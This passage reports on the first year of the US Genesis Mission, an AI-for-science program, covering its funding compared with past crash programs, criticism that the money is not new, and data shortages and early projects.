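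By November about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion in computing time, access to AI models and other help (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The table compares these sums with spending on other efforts. It assumes a US economy of about $31 trillion and treats all the Genesis commitments as spent in a single year, which overstates annual spending.

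| Effort | Share of the economy |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo, at their peaks | 0.4% of US GDP |
| Data centers, 2026–2030 | about 0.7% of world GDP |
| Genesis Mission, all pledges in one year | about 0.02% of US GDP |
| Human Genome Project, average year | about 0.002% of US GDP |

Money still limits Genesis, so it is less informative than the crash programs about physical limits on speed. Its director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding." The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee has recommended up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, but Congress has not passed a final budget.

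Critics say that much of the money is not new and comes at the expense of other research. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of the early awards to the department's regular budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu 2026) warned that cuts at the agencies leading the work could undermine the program's goals. Gil agrees that the program needs more money but says it is making good progress, citing its growth from about 40 partner organizations in July to around 70 in November.

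After one year the program has a computing platform, partners and a list of projects, but no measured effect on the pace of discovery. Most of the competitive projects are a few months old, so this record provides almost no evidence about what AI can do for science.

One limit is the shortage of usable data. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing existing datasets for AI still requires a huge amount of effort. Some of the new projects address this shortage. One, led by the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, because AI models have too few examples to learn from. Another will develop AI to run the national laboratories' particle accelerators, which could produce more measurements from the same machines.

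The department's budget request for 2027 would add money for AI but close a facility that measures clouds and radiation in the atmosphere and end most of the department's management of environmental data, according to AIP. AI could help researchers learn more from existing atmospheric records, but it could not recover the observations that the facility would have made.
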